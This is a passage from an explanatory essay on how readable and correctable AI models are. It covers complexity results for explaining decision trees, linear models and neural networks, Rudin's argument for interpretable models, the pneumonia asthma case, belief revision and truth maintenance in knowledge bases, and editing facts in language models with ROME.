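| Job, no debt | on | on | 2E − 2D − 1 | 1 |
| Job and debt | on | off | 0.32E + 0.24D − 1 | −0.44 |
| No job, no debt | off | off | −1 | −1 |
| No job, debt | on | off | 0.32E + 0.24D − 1 | −0.76 |

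The formula *adds* 0.24 for applicants in debt. Someone who read only that formula might think the lender preferred people who owed money. But for someone with a job, debt also switches off h2, which lowers the score by far more, so the score falls from 1 to −0.44. For someone without a job, h2 is off either way, so debt raises the score, but not enough to change the verdict.

Since each unit is either on or off, a network with n units has at most 2ⁿ of these activation patterns, each with its own formula. Ten units allow 1,024 patterns and 30 allow more than a billion. Nobody could read a billion formulas, and networks in ordinary use have far more than 30 units.

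This is only an upper limit. If a network has two numerical inputs and a single layer of 30 ReLUs, each unit divides the possible inputs along a straight line. Thirty lines cut a plane into at most 466 regions, so at most 466 patterns can occur. Many patterns may also have nearly the same formula.

The number of combinations doesn't distinguish networks from knowledge bases either. Thirty if-then rules, each of which may or may not apply to a case, also allow up to a billion combinations. The rules are easier to read than a network because each makes sense without the others.

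### Which questions can a computer answer about a model?

People don't have to read a whole model if a computer can reliably answer their questions about it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard such questions are to answer for decision trees, linear models and ReLU networks whose inputs are all yes-or-no facts.

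Consider an applicant whom the lender refuses because she has a job but is in debt. One change, clearing the debt, would reverse the verdict. Being in debt is a "sufficient reason" for the refusal, because it guarantees a refusal whatever the other facts are. And if all anyone knows about a person is that they have a job, the lender approves one of the two possible applicants. Barceló and colleagues studied general versions of these questions:

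| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could changing k or fewer facts reverse the verdict? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular facts guarantee the verdict? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with k or fewer facts? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some facts are fixed, how many of the possible cases get a yes? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

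"Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a method that is always fast for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than these, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting, are harder still.

In a linear model, each fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount from the score. A program can therefore find the fewest changes that reverse an approval by making the change that lowers the score most, then the next most damaging one, until the decision flips. In a network, one change can switch hidden units on or off and alter the effect of every other change. The best pair of changes might not include the best single change, so the same method may not find the smallest set.

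These results support the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. They don't rank trees against linear models, because counting is easier with trees and finding the shortest sufficient reason is easier with linear models. Counting with linear models is less of a problem than it appears in the table. A program can do it quickly if the weights are small whole numbers, and can otherwise approximate the count well. Under standard assumptions, no comparable approximation method exists for neural networks.

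Depth also appears to matter. Barceló and colleagues show that, under another widely held assumption, the first question is strictly harder for a class of networks with 36 layers than for the same class with 6.

All of this concerns the worst case. There are 174,436 ways to change up to five facts out of 30, and a computer can try them all on any small network in moments. With 1,000 facts there are more than 8 trillion ways, though a particular trained network may have regularities that make the search easier. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge the worst-case limitation, and also that their questions concern single decisions, not a model's overall behaviour. They don't claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability for people.

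The questions also treat every combination of facts as possible, so a change that reverses the verdict may describe an applicant who couldn't exist. *Hard to Explain* (2024) examines how hard similar questions are to answer when explanations have to stay within the kind of data the model is meant for.

"Fast" is relative to the size of the model, and models that do the same job can differ hugely in size. Suppose a system has to determine whether an odd number of 30 facts are true. Changing any one fact changes the answer, so every path through a decision tree has to check all 30, and the tree needs over a billion leaves. A small network can do the same job. A method that is fast for the size of the tree may therefore take longer than one that is slow for the size of the network.

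Not every readable model has this advantage. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting is hard for networks by showing that a network can imitate any logical formula. A knowledge base with unrestricted "and", "or" and "not" conditions can contain any logical formula directly, so counting is just as hard for it. Counting is easier for trees and linear models because they are more limited in what they can express.

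### Unnecessary conditions in a decision tree

Even a small decision tree may not show clearly why it produced a particular output. People usually explain the output by giving the path that led to it, but Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, show that this path often contains conditions that weren't needed to determine the output.

The lender's policy provides an example. Suppose the tree asks about the job first:

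```
Has a job?
  no  → refuse
  yes → In debt?
          yes → refuse
          no  → approve
```

The tree refuses everyone in debt, so having a job is irrelevant for the applicant with a job and a debt. Yet her path is "has a job and is in debt, so refuse", and a reader could infer that having a job counted against her. Asking about debt first would fix this path, but an applicant with no debt and no job would then get the explanation "has no debt and has no job, so refuse", in which having no debt is irrelevant. Every tree for this simple policy has at least one path with a redundant condition.

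The problem gets worse as policies get longer. If the lender has 30 requirements and the tree checks them in turn, someone who fails only the last one gets a path with 30 conditions, though only the last matters. Izza and colleagues prove that the number of unnecessary conditions can grow without limit, even in the smallest possible tree for a task, and that only a very restricted class of functions has a tree with no redundancy. In their experiments, they found redundant conditions in trees from several learning algorithms, trees that other researchers had published as examples, and trees that were provably optimal. They worry that in medicine an unnecessary condition could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter.

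A program can efficiently remove the unnecessary conditions from a path. It tries removing each condition in turn. If every ending compatible with the remaining conditions has the same verdict as the original path, the program leaves the condition out. Otherwise it puts the condition back. In practice this takes negligible time, so a lender could easily do it for every refusal.

The program stops when nothing more can be removed from the explanation, but the result isn't always the shortest one. Suppose a lender approves anyone who owns a home, and also anyone with both a job and savings. If an applicant has all three and the program tries removing the home first, it succeeds, because the job and savings are enough for approval. It then has to keep both. "Owns a home" would have been shorter, but Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the shortest explanation is NP-complete for trees.

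## Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

Small decision trees and short lists of rules are the easiest models to check, but a lender who uses one may have to accept more bad loans. How many more depends on whether people write the rules or a program learns them, and on the kind of data.

### Why hand-written rules lost ground

Writing knowledge down by hand is slow, as Cyc's builders found, and even a tiny model can be hard to get right. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a collaborator who spent months on a medical scoring system, a short list of findings with points for each. He kept adding and removing findings and rounding the points until a learning program helped him.

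Some of what experts know may be impossible to extract. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others, for example, but usually can't explain how.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising AI in the 1960s, thought this was true of most skill. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow rules, whereas experts size up a situation and respond. An expert who has to give a programmer rules must therefore go back to thinking like a beginner. MYCIN's ratings suggest that stated rules can still match specialists in a narrow field. A neural network that recognises faces also follows formal rules, for multiplying and adding numbers, but nobody managed to write rules for recognising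 faces in terms that people understand.

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, argues that building researchers' knowledge of a subject into AI systems helps for a while, but that methods using far more computation to search through possibilities or learn from data eventually overtake this approach. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton chose fields where those methods had already won, and his chess example is mixed, because Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, combined its enormous search with a great deal of chess knowledge that people had put in. His lesson also concerns knowledge that people write, so a program might still learn a readable model from data.

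### The asthma pattern

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and safer for them.

Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, and logistic regression, a readable weighted sum, had 0.77. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

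A less accurate program that learned if-then rules found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below average. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix that pattern, but they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, for example, the network might treat pregnancy as a sign of low risk. They chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct the problem by changing one weight.

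Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model (GAM), which replaces each weight with a curve:

```
g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)
```

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to log odds, the logarithm of the probability of death divided by the probability of survival. β₀ is a baseline. Each curve f gives the points that one feature, such as age, adds or subtracts. If every curve is a straight line, the model is a logistic regression. A GA²M adds terms for some pairs of features, such as age and cancer, and people can view each term as a heat map.

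A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. In the pneumonia model, being 86 adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the other terms add nothing, the total is at least −0.85, which is a risk of at least about 30%.

Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. They also used the method on a much larger dataset to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving.

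| Model | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA²M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The GA²M scored highest on pneumonia and very slightly below boosted trees on readmission. The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues say the 1990s networks scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on this pneumonia dataset, so the best of them may have matched the GA²M.

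The curves also did better than categories written by doctors. For the original study, medical experts had divided age into ten ranges and divided other measurements in a similar way. When the GA²M used these ranges instead of the exact numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The pneumonia model has 56 terms, few enough for a doctor to look through. Its graph for asthma showed the old pattern, in which asthma appeared to lower the risk. A doctor could set that term to zero or redraw the graph so that asthma raised the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients got earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s researchers had readable models too, but they had not recognised these two patterns. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so nobody is likely to read them all, although usually fewer than 100 matter for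 a given patient.

### Predicting deaths and preventing them

The asthma pattern was an accurate prediction and a dangerous guide to treatment. Some invented figures make the difference clear:

| | Risk of death with the usual care | Risk of death if sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 8% | 30% |
| No asthma | 12% | 15% |

A model trained on hospital records learns the first column, which is what an insurer needs to predict how many patients will die under current practice. A doctor deciding whom to send home needs the second column, but the records contain little evidence about it because hospitals rarely sent asthma patients home. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) says the pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment.

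More testing on the same kind of records wouldn't reveal the problem. The patients in the test set received the same care as those in the training set, so a model scores better if it gives asthma patients a low risk, and correcting the model lowers its measured accuracy. To find the problem, someone has to know how hospitals treat asthma patients. Even then, setting the asthma term to zero only treats asthma as irrelevant, and the doctor needs other evidence to estimate how much it raises the risk for a patient at home.

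Removing asthma from the data and retraining might not work either. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves for the remaining features can change when a correlated feature is removed. The curve for wheezing, for instance, might then include part of the asthma pattern.

The graphs therefore accurately show how the model uses each feature, but not what would happen if someone changed that feature or the patient's treatment. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a way to learn readable rules for fields such as healthcare and credit, similarly warns against treating the learned cut-offs as causal or diagnostic thresholds before validating them with knowledge of the field.

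### The case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions and relying on a second model to explain them. The second model can't match the black box in every case, because then it could replace the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, its explanations are wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which ones to believe. Even if the second model produces the same outputs, it might use different features to get them.

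Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS might not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS seems to use its inputs in a non-linear way that ProPublica's model could not reproduce. (A score can still affect racial groups unequally without using race.)

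Rudin compares COMPAS with a list that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

```
If aged 18–20 and male                       → predict arrest
Else if aged 21–23 with 2–3 prior offences   → predict arrest
Else if more than 3 prior offences           → predict arrest
Else                                         → predict no arrest
```

The list predicts arrests within two years. On the Broward County records, it makes both kinds of mistake, false alarms and missed arrests, about as often as COMPAS. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

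```
share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules
```

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take too long, but CORELS can skip most of them by proving that they can't be the best. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

A lawyer can see, and object, that the list flags a 19-year-old man with no previous offences but not a woman with the same history. A judge can see that it leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS omits this too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get each one wrong 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms will contain an error, compared with about 3% if the form needs three pieces of information.

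The comparison is weaker evidence about accuracy. Experts designed COMPAS, so it is not a learned model, and Rudin believes that people could understand it if the company published it. So the list matched a model that is secret but may not be complicated. Both could also predict poorly. If new arrests depend mostly on things that nobody recorded, no model can predict them very well, and a simple model will be only slightly less accurate than a complicated one.

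Rudin has better evidence from criminal justice and credit scoring. She cites studies in which readable models predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine learning methods. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition and told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team won a prize with a readable additive model, and she reports that readable models performed no worse than black boxes on FICO's data.

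She also argues that reading a model can make the next one more accurate. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The researchers gained far more by interpreting the results, correcting mistakes in the data and training again.

### Why a simple model can be nearly as good

Rudin explains these results with Rashomon sets, named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. A dataset's Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

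```
R(ε) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε }
```

F is the collection of models that researchers are willing to consider, and ε is the extra error they will tolerate. Because data are limited, many models in F may make different predictions but fit the data almost equally well, with extra error no greater than ε. Rudin reasons that if this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes one simple enough to read. She suspects that such large sets are common, partly because very different algorithms often score about the same. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists or that a program can find it.

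Suppose a lender tests a model on 1,000 loans and the model predicts 80% of them correctly. The standard error, a measure of how much chance affects that figure, is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. A readable model that gets 79% right might be just as good. With a million test loans, the standard error is 0.04 points, so a one-point difference would almost certainly be real. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest when data are scarce or noisy.

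The same abundance of good models makes any one of them harder to interpret. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that GAMs with similar accuracy can have very different curves. To take an extreme example, if savings equaled income for everyone in a lender's records, a score of 2 × income and a score of income + savings would make identical predictions, but only the second would appear to reward saving. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) reviews several such ambiguities and calls for restraint in describing these models as interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

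### How large is the gap on tables?

Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet with meaningful column labels. The statistician David Hand found that simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets, according to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020).

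Newer tests show a clearer gap. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods with Elo ratings, as chess players are ranked, by comparing their results on the same datasets. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1000, as *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains. The readable contender is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a modern relative of the pneumonia model. These are the results for single models after tuning:

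| Method | Type | Elo | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | Readable additive model | 1236 | 15.0% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1450 | 9.0% |
| TabM | Neural network | 1455 | 7.7% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1475 | 7.8% |

By the standard Elo formula, EBM should beat CatBoost on about one dataset in five. The last column measures how much lower the best method's error is on each dataset. EBM's disadvantage is therefore consistent but often modest, and a lender could reasonably accept it in exchange for a model that staff can check.

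The strongest opaque models have since improved. Tabular foundation models are neural networks that learn from many tables before making predictions about a new one. On a later TabArena leaderboard of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (2026), one of these models, EXAONE-Tabular, wins 87% of its comparisons. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) adapts such a model to make it easier to inspect, so that each prediction is a weighted combination of known cases. When the adapted model is most accurate, the weight is spread over the equivalent of 11% to 29% of those cases, which could mean hundreds of rows. Using fewer cases makes the predictions easier to inspect but less accurate.

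Additive models have improved too. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested their own GA²M on 300 datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. They also compared it with LightGBM on 22 datasets, testing both models on a whole region of cases that had been removed from the training data. Their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of them. That matters to a lender whose future applicants may not resemble past ones, though the researchers designed both the model and the test.

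It is less clear that people could read this model. It has a term for every pair of features, so the pneumonia data would need 1,035 heat maps, compared with ten in Caruana and colleagues' version. Koike (2026) says in *BAM* that even EBM's graphs are often too irregular for people to interpret or check against what they know. He restricts each pair of features to a simple, smooth shape. On six datasets, his models are about as accurate as standard GAMs and come close to GA²Ms.

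*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and a method that searches for short equations did best at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently best at predicting categories. A lender choosing a readable model for yes-or-no decisions therefore can't rely on average results and has to try several on its own records. Rudin proposes that any organisation introducing a black box should have to report how accurate the readable alternatives are, so that buyers can see how much accuracy, if any, the black box adds.

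### Language and images

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) observes that deep neural networks generally perform best where data are plentiful. No readable model performs nearly as well at general language tasks. An additive model with one term per word would give "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score. Adding terms for ordered pairs of words would distinguish these two sentences, but the meaning of a long document depends on far larger combinations. Anyone who needs a program to understand ordinary correspondence therefore has to trust it on grounds other than readability, such as a record of reliability.

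Images cause a similar problem, because a single pixel has no fixed meaning. If a bird moves slightly to the left, almost every pixel may change while the right answer stays the same. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in vision, but argues that researchers can build some interpretability into the networks. Her example is a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images and adds up the similarities. It may identify a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows. Such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

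These comparisons produce the answer, so they are better than an explanation added afterwards. But the network also learns what counts as similar, so a person can see that it matched two throats without knowing whether it responded to their colour, texture or the lighting. Only the last step is readable, so the network as a whole is not interpretable.

Programs can learn fully readable theories when the problem is small enough. *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that writes logical rules to explain what it has observed. The program was tested on rhythms, simple tunes and intelligence-test sequences. It clearly outperformed the neural networks it was compared with and reached human-level scores on the intelligence tests. But each sequence contained less than 300 bits of data, about as much as 37 characters of plain text,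 and the program received it as ready-made symbols.

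## Which kind of system is easier to correct?

Suppose a firm called Arden moves its registered office from Ireland to Sweden, and a system that answers questions about firms still has the old address. To correct it, someone has to find the outdated fact, change it, make sure Arden's tax regime and currency change too, and check that the answers about other firms are still right. A knowledge base makes most of this easier than a language model does, but only if people have recorded how its statements depend on each other.

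### Beliefs with reasons attached

A simplified tax knowledge base might contain two rules: a firm pays tax in the country of its registered office, and it keeps its accounts in that country's currency. If the knowledge base also records that a firm called Arden has its registered office in Ireland, the inference engine can conclude that Arden pays Irish tax and keeps its accounts in euros. Many systems store such conclusions to avoid deriving them again. If someone then changes only the address, to one in Sweden, the stored conclusion that Arden uses euros remains, although the rules now imply Swedish kronor.

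A truth maintenance system prevents this by storing a justification with each conclusion, which lists the facts and rules it came from. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes algorithms that use these justifications to update a program's beliefs when someone adds or retracts a statement. In the table, Arden still has staff in Ireland, and another rule requires any firm with an office or staff there to file Irish payroll returns.

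| Belief | Justification | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Office in Ireland | A person entered it | Withdrawn |
| Pays Irish tax | Office in Ireland; tax rule | Withdrawn |
| Accounts in euros | Office in Ireland; currency rule; Ireland uses the euro | Withdrawn |
| Files Irish payroll returns | Payroll rule, with either the office or the staff in Ireland | Kept |
| Office in Sweden | A person entered it | Added |
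| Pays Swedish tax | Office in Sweden; tax rule | Added |
| Accounts in kronor | Office in Sweden; currency rule; Sweden uses the krona | Added |

The payroll belief loses one of its two justifications, but the system keeps it because the other still holds. The system has to examine only the beliefs connected to the address, so the size of the rest of the knowledge base hardly matters.

Support also has to be well founded, meaning that it leads back to something other than the belief itself. Suppose one rule derives the currency of a firm's bank account from the currency of its accounts, and another does the reverse. After the move, "accounts in euros" and "bank account in euros" would still justify each other. A truth maintenance system withdraws both because neither leads back to a statement that someone entered.

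The justifications also help to find faults. When a program runs into a contradiction, it can trace the contradiction to the assumptions that produced it and revise one of them, a method Doyle called dependency-directed backtracking. A program might make eleven yes-or-no assumptions in turn and then find a contradiction caused entirely by the first. A simple search that always revises its latest choice would try all 1,024 combinations of the other ten before changing the first. With the justifications, the program can identify the first assumption as the cause and revise it immediately.

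All of this depends on the links being in the system. If a clerk typed in "Arden keeps its accounts in euros" as a separate fact, nothing connects it to the address, so it stays in the knowledge base after Arden moves. The knowledge base then has Arden's accounts in both euros and kronor. A rule that a firm has only one currency of account would let the system detect the conflict, but it would still have to choose which belief to give up.

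### Logic does not choose the culprit

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this decision since the 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes the dominant theory, the AGM model. The model is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents beliefs as a set of sentences and gives conditions, called postulates, for changing that set rationally. Six basic postulates cover revision, which means accepting a new belief and removing whatever conflicts with it.

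| Postulate | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Success | The result includes the new belief. |
| Consistency | The result contains no contradiction, unless the new belief is itself contradictory. |
| Vacuity | If the new belief conflicts with nothing, no old belief goes. |
| Inclusion | The result contains nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs and the new one together. |
| Closure | The result includes everything that follows from it. |
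| Extensionality | Two logically equivalent ways of stating the new belief have the same effect. |

The model builds revision out of two simpler operations:

```
K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p
```

K is the set of beliefs, p is the new belief and ¬p is its denial. The operation ÷ removes a belief, along with enough others that the remaining beliefs no longer imply it, and + adds a belief and its consequences. To accept that Arden's office is in Sweden, a system first removes the belief that it isn't, which follows from the Irish address, and then adds the belief that it is.

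Now suppose nobody has mentioned a move, but an auditor reports that Arden does not pay Irish tax. The address and the tax rule together imply that it does, so at least one of them is wrong. The postulates allow the system to drop either one and keep the other. They even allow it to drop every earlier belief that doesn't follow from the auditor's report. The problem grows with the length of the argument. If a false conclusion depended on a hundred premises, as some of Cyc's might, logic would show only that at least one of them was false.

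The AGM model therefore adds a selection function, which picks the best among the ways of keeping as many beliefs as possible. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by their "epistemic entrenchment", or how useful they are in inquiry, and giving up the least entrenched. A law of nature explains more than a single fact does, so the fact should usually go. For Arden, this would mean keeping the tax rule and doubting the address, which is right if the firm has moved but wrong if it is still in Ireland and the actual law exempts firms run from abroad. Someone who knows about firms and tax has to supply the ranking.

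The AGM postulates also allow a system to keep a belief after the reason for it is gone. Suppose a system believed that Arden needed an Irish auditor only because Arden had an Irish office. After the move, an AGM system may keep that belief as long as nothing contradicts it, while a truth maintenance system would withdraw it.

Recovery, the most disputed postulate, requires that if a system removes a belief and later puts it back, all the original beliefs return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source later confirms that she had a child. Under recovery, the reader must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for this was the novel. A system that records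 the source of each belief could avoid this mistake by withdrawing everything that came from the book.

Even Success can be disputed, since it can be reasonable to reject new information. For example, a knowledge base that accepts every correction will also accept mistaken ones, such as a clerk's typing errors.

### Twelve changes a day

The best-known record of what upkeep involves in practice comes from XCON, an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers. A typical machine had about 90 components, including cabinets, cables and drives, and many rules about which could go together. John McDermott (not the Drew McDermott who criticized wishful mnemonics) wrote XCON after Digital had failed to write a conventional program for the job. Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000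 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year. If that accuracy held throughout, between 1,600 and 4,000 orders contained mistakes.

Soloway et al. (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it to make maintenance easier.

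XCON's design helps explain the difficulty. It started from the customer's order and applied whichever rules matched, and each rule added to a partly built specification that other rules could then match. Changing a rule for adding cabinets might therefore affect any rule that reacted to cabinets, and the text of the changed rule would not list them. Each rule could be easy to read even though its effects on the others were hard to predict. MYCIN's rules had a similar problem, because some depended on the order in which people had entered them.

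XCON is only one system, and its upkeep was probably heavier than that of a knowledge base about teeth or grammar, because the products it described kept changing. Its history also supports explicit knowledge in one respect, since it went on configuring computers while people replaced thousands of its rules each year, though the company had to pay staff to do this.

### Writing a new fact into the weights

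A language model has no line that contains Arden's address. The most direct way to change its answer is fine-tuning, which continues the training on a small set of new examples. Training on "Arden's registered office is in Sweden" makes "Sweden" more likely after the rest of the sentence. But the same weights help produce answers about other firms, and nothing in the example prevents those answers from changing too.

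In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to make a more precise change. They first looked for where a model retrieves a fact, using a method they call causal tracing. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all the activations. Next, they added noise to the words "Space Needle", so that the model often failed to answer "Seattle". They then ran the noisy prompt again, restoring one recorded activation at a time to see which would bring back the right answer.

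The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues concluded that certain weight tables in the middle layers work like a store of keys and values. The key is a pattern of activations for the subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value is a pattern that carries the subject's properties.

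Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), writes a new value for one key:

```
new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)
```

W is the weight table, k is the subject's key and v is the new value. C summarises the keys that the table usually receives, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. The formula makes the table return exactly v for the key k while changing what it returns for the usual keys as little as possible. The update is called "rank-one" because every row of the table changes by a multiple of the same list of numbers.

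A table with one row and two weights can show how it works. A firm's total is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by the matching number in the firm's key. A positive total means Ireland and a negative one means Sweden. The weights start at (1, 0), and the edit should change Arden's total from 1 to −1. If C is based on the keys of Arden and a second firm, Birch, the formula adds (−2, 2) to the weights.

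| Firm | Key | Total with weights (1, 0) | Total with weights (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | (1, 0) | 1, Ireland | −1, Sweden |
| Birch | (1, 1) | 1, Ireland | 1, Ireland |
| Cedar | (1, 0.2) | 1, Ireland | −0.6, Sweden |

Birch stays in Ireland because the formula included its key. Cedar was not in the sample, and its key resembles Arden's, so the edit unintentionally moves Cedar to Sweden. A real table has far more weights, which makes such errors easier to avoid, but it also has far more keys whose results must not change.

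Meng and colleagues tested ROME with false statements, such as one that puts the Space Needle in Paris, so that a model couldn't succeed by already knowing the answer. An edit succeeded if the new answer became more probable than the old one. For nearby subjects, which should not change, the original answer had to remain more probable. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Nearby subjects |
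|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning spread the new fact to related subjects. Limiting the fine-tuning protected those subjects, but the model then often failed to use the new fact when the wording changed. ROME did well on both measures, but its edits worked in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so the second sentence needs its own edit. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to update those facts on a large scale.

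### Does the currency change too?

None of those tests checked whether an edited model also got the consequences of a new fact right. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested this with six kinds of question in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. The table applies each kind to Arden and gives ROME's accuracy on GPT-2 XL, averaged over recent facts, random facts and facts about popular subjects.

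| What the question tests | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Is Arden based in Scandinavia? | 26.5% |
| Combining the new fact with facts about Sweden | What is the currency of the country where Arden is based? | 37.9% |
| Reaching the new fact through something else | Maria works for Arden. Where is her employer based? | 37.7% |
| Other names for the subject | Where is Arden Holdings based? | At least 86.8% |
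| Keeping other items in a list | After an edit adds a Swedish branch, does Arden still have its French one? | Varied greatly |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | Who founded Arden? | 37.6% |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and asked only questions whose underlying facts the model had produced correctly before the edit. A model that failed the currency question therefore contained both the new address and Sweden's currency, but didn't combine them. The last row is just as worrying, because the founder has nothing to do with the move. ROME's good score on nearby subjects did not reflect this damage to the edited subject.

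Failures were often worse than repeating the old answer. When Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on GPT-NeoX, a larger model, only 24% repeated the original fact. In 40%, the model answered with something like "unknown", and in 36% it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text.

Cohen and colleagues got the best results without changing the weights. They put the new fact at the start of the prompt, introduced by "Imagine that", and then asked the question. On LLaMA, a 2023 model from Meta, this beat ROME by 29 percentage points. The added sentence is explicit knowledge that a person can read and replace, like the documents a search tool retrieves. But it doesn't correct the model, which gives the old address again as soon as someone leaves the sentence out.

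These models were small by current standards, and larger ones handled the consequences of an edit better. But *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026), which generates test questions from logical rules, still finds that editing methods do significantly worse on related knowledge than on the edited fact.

### Why 96% became 38.5%

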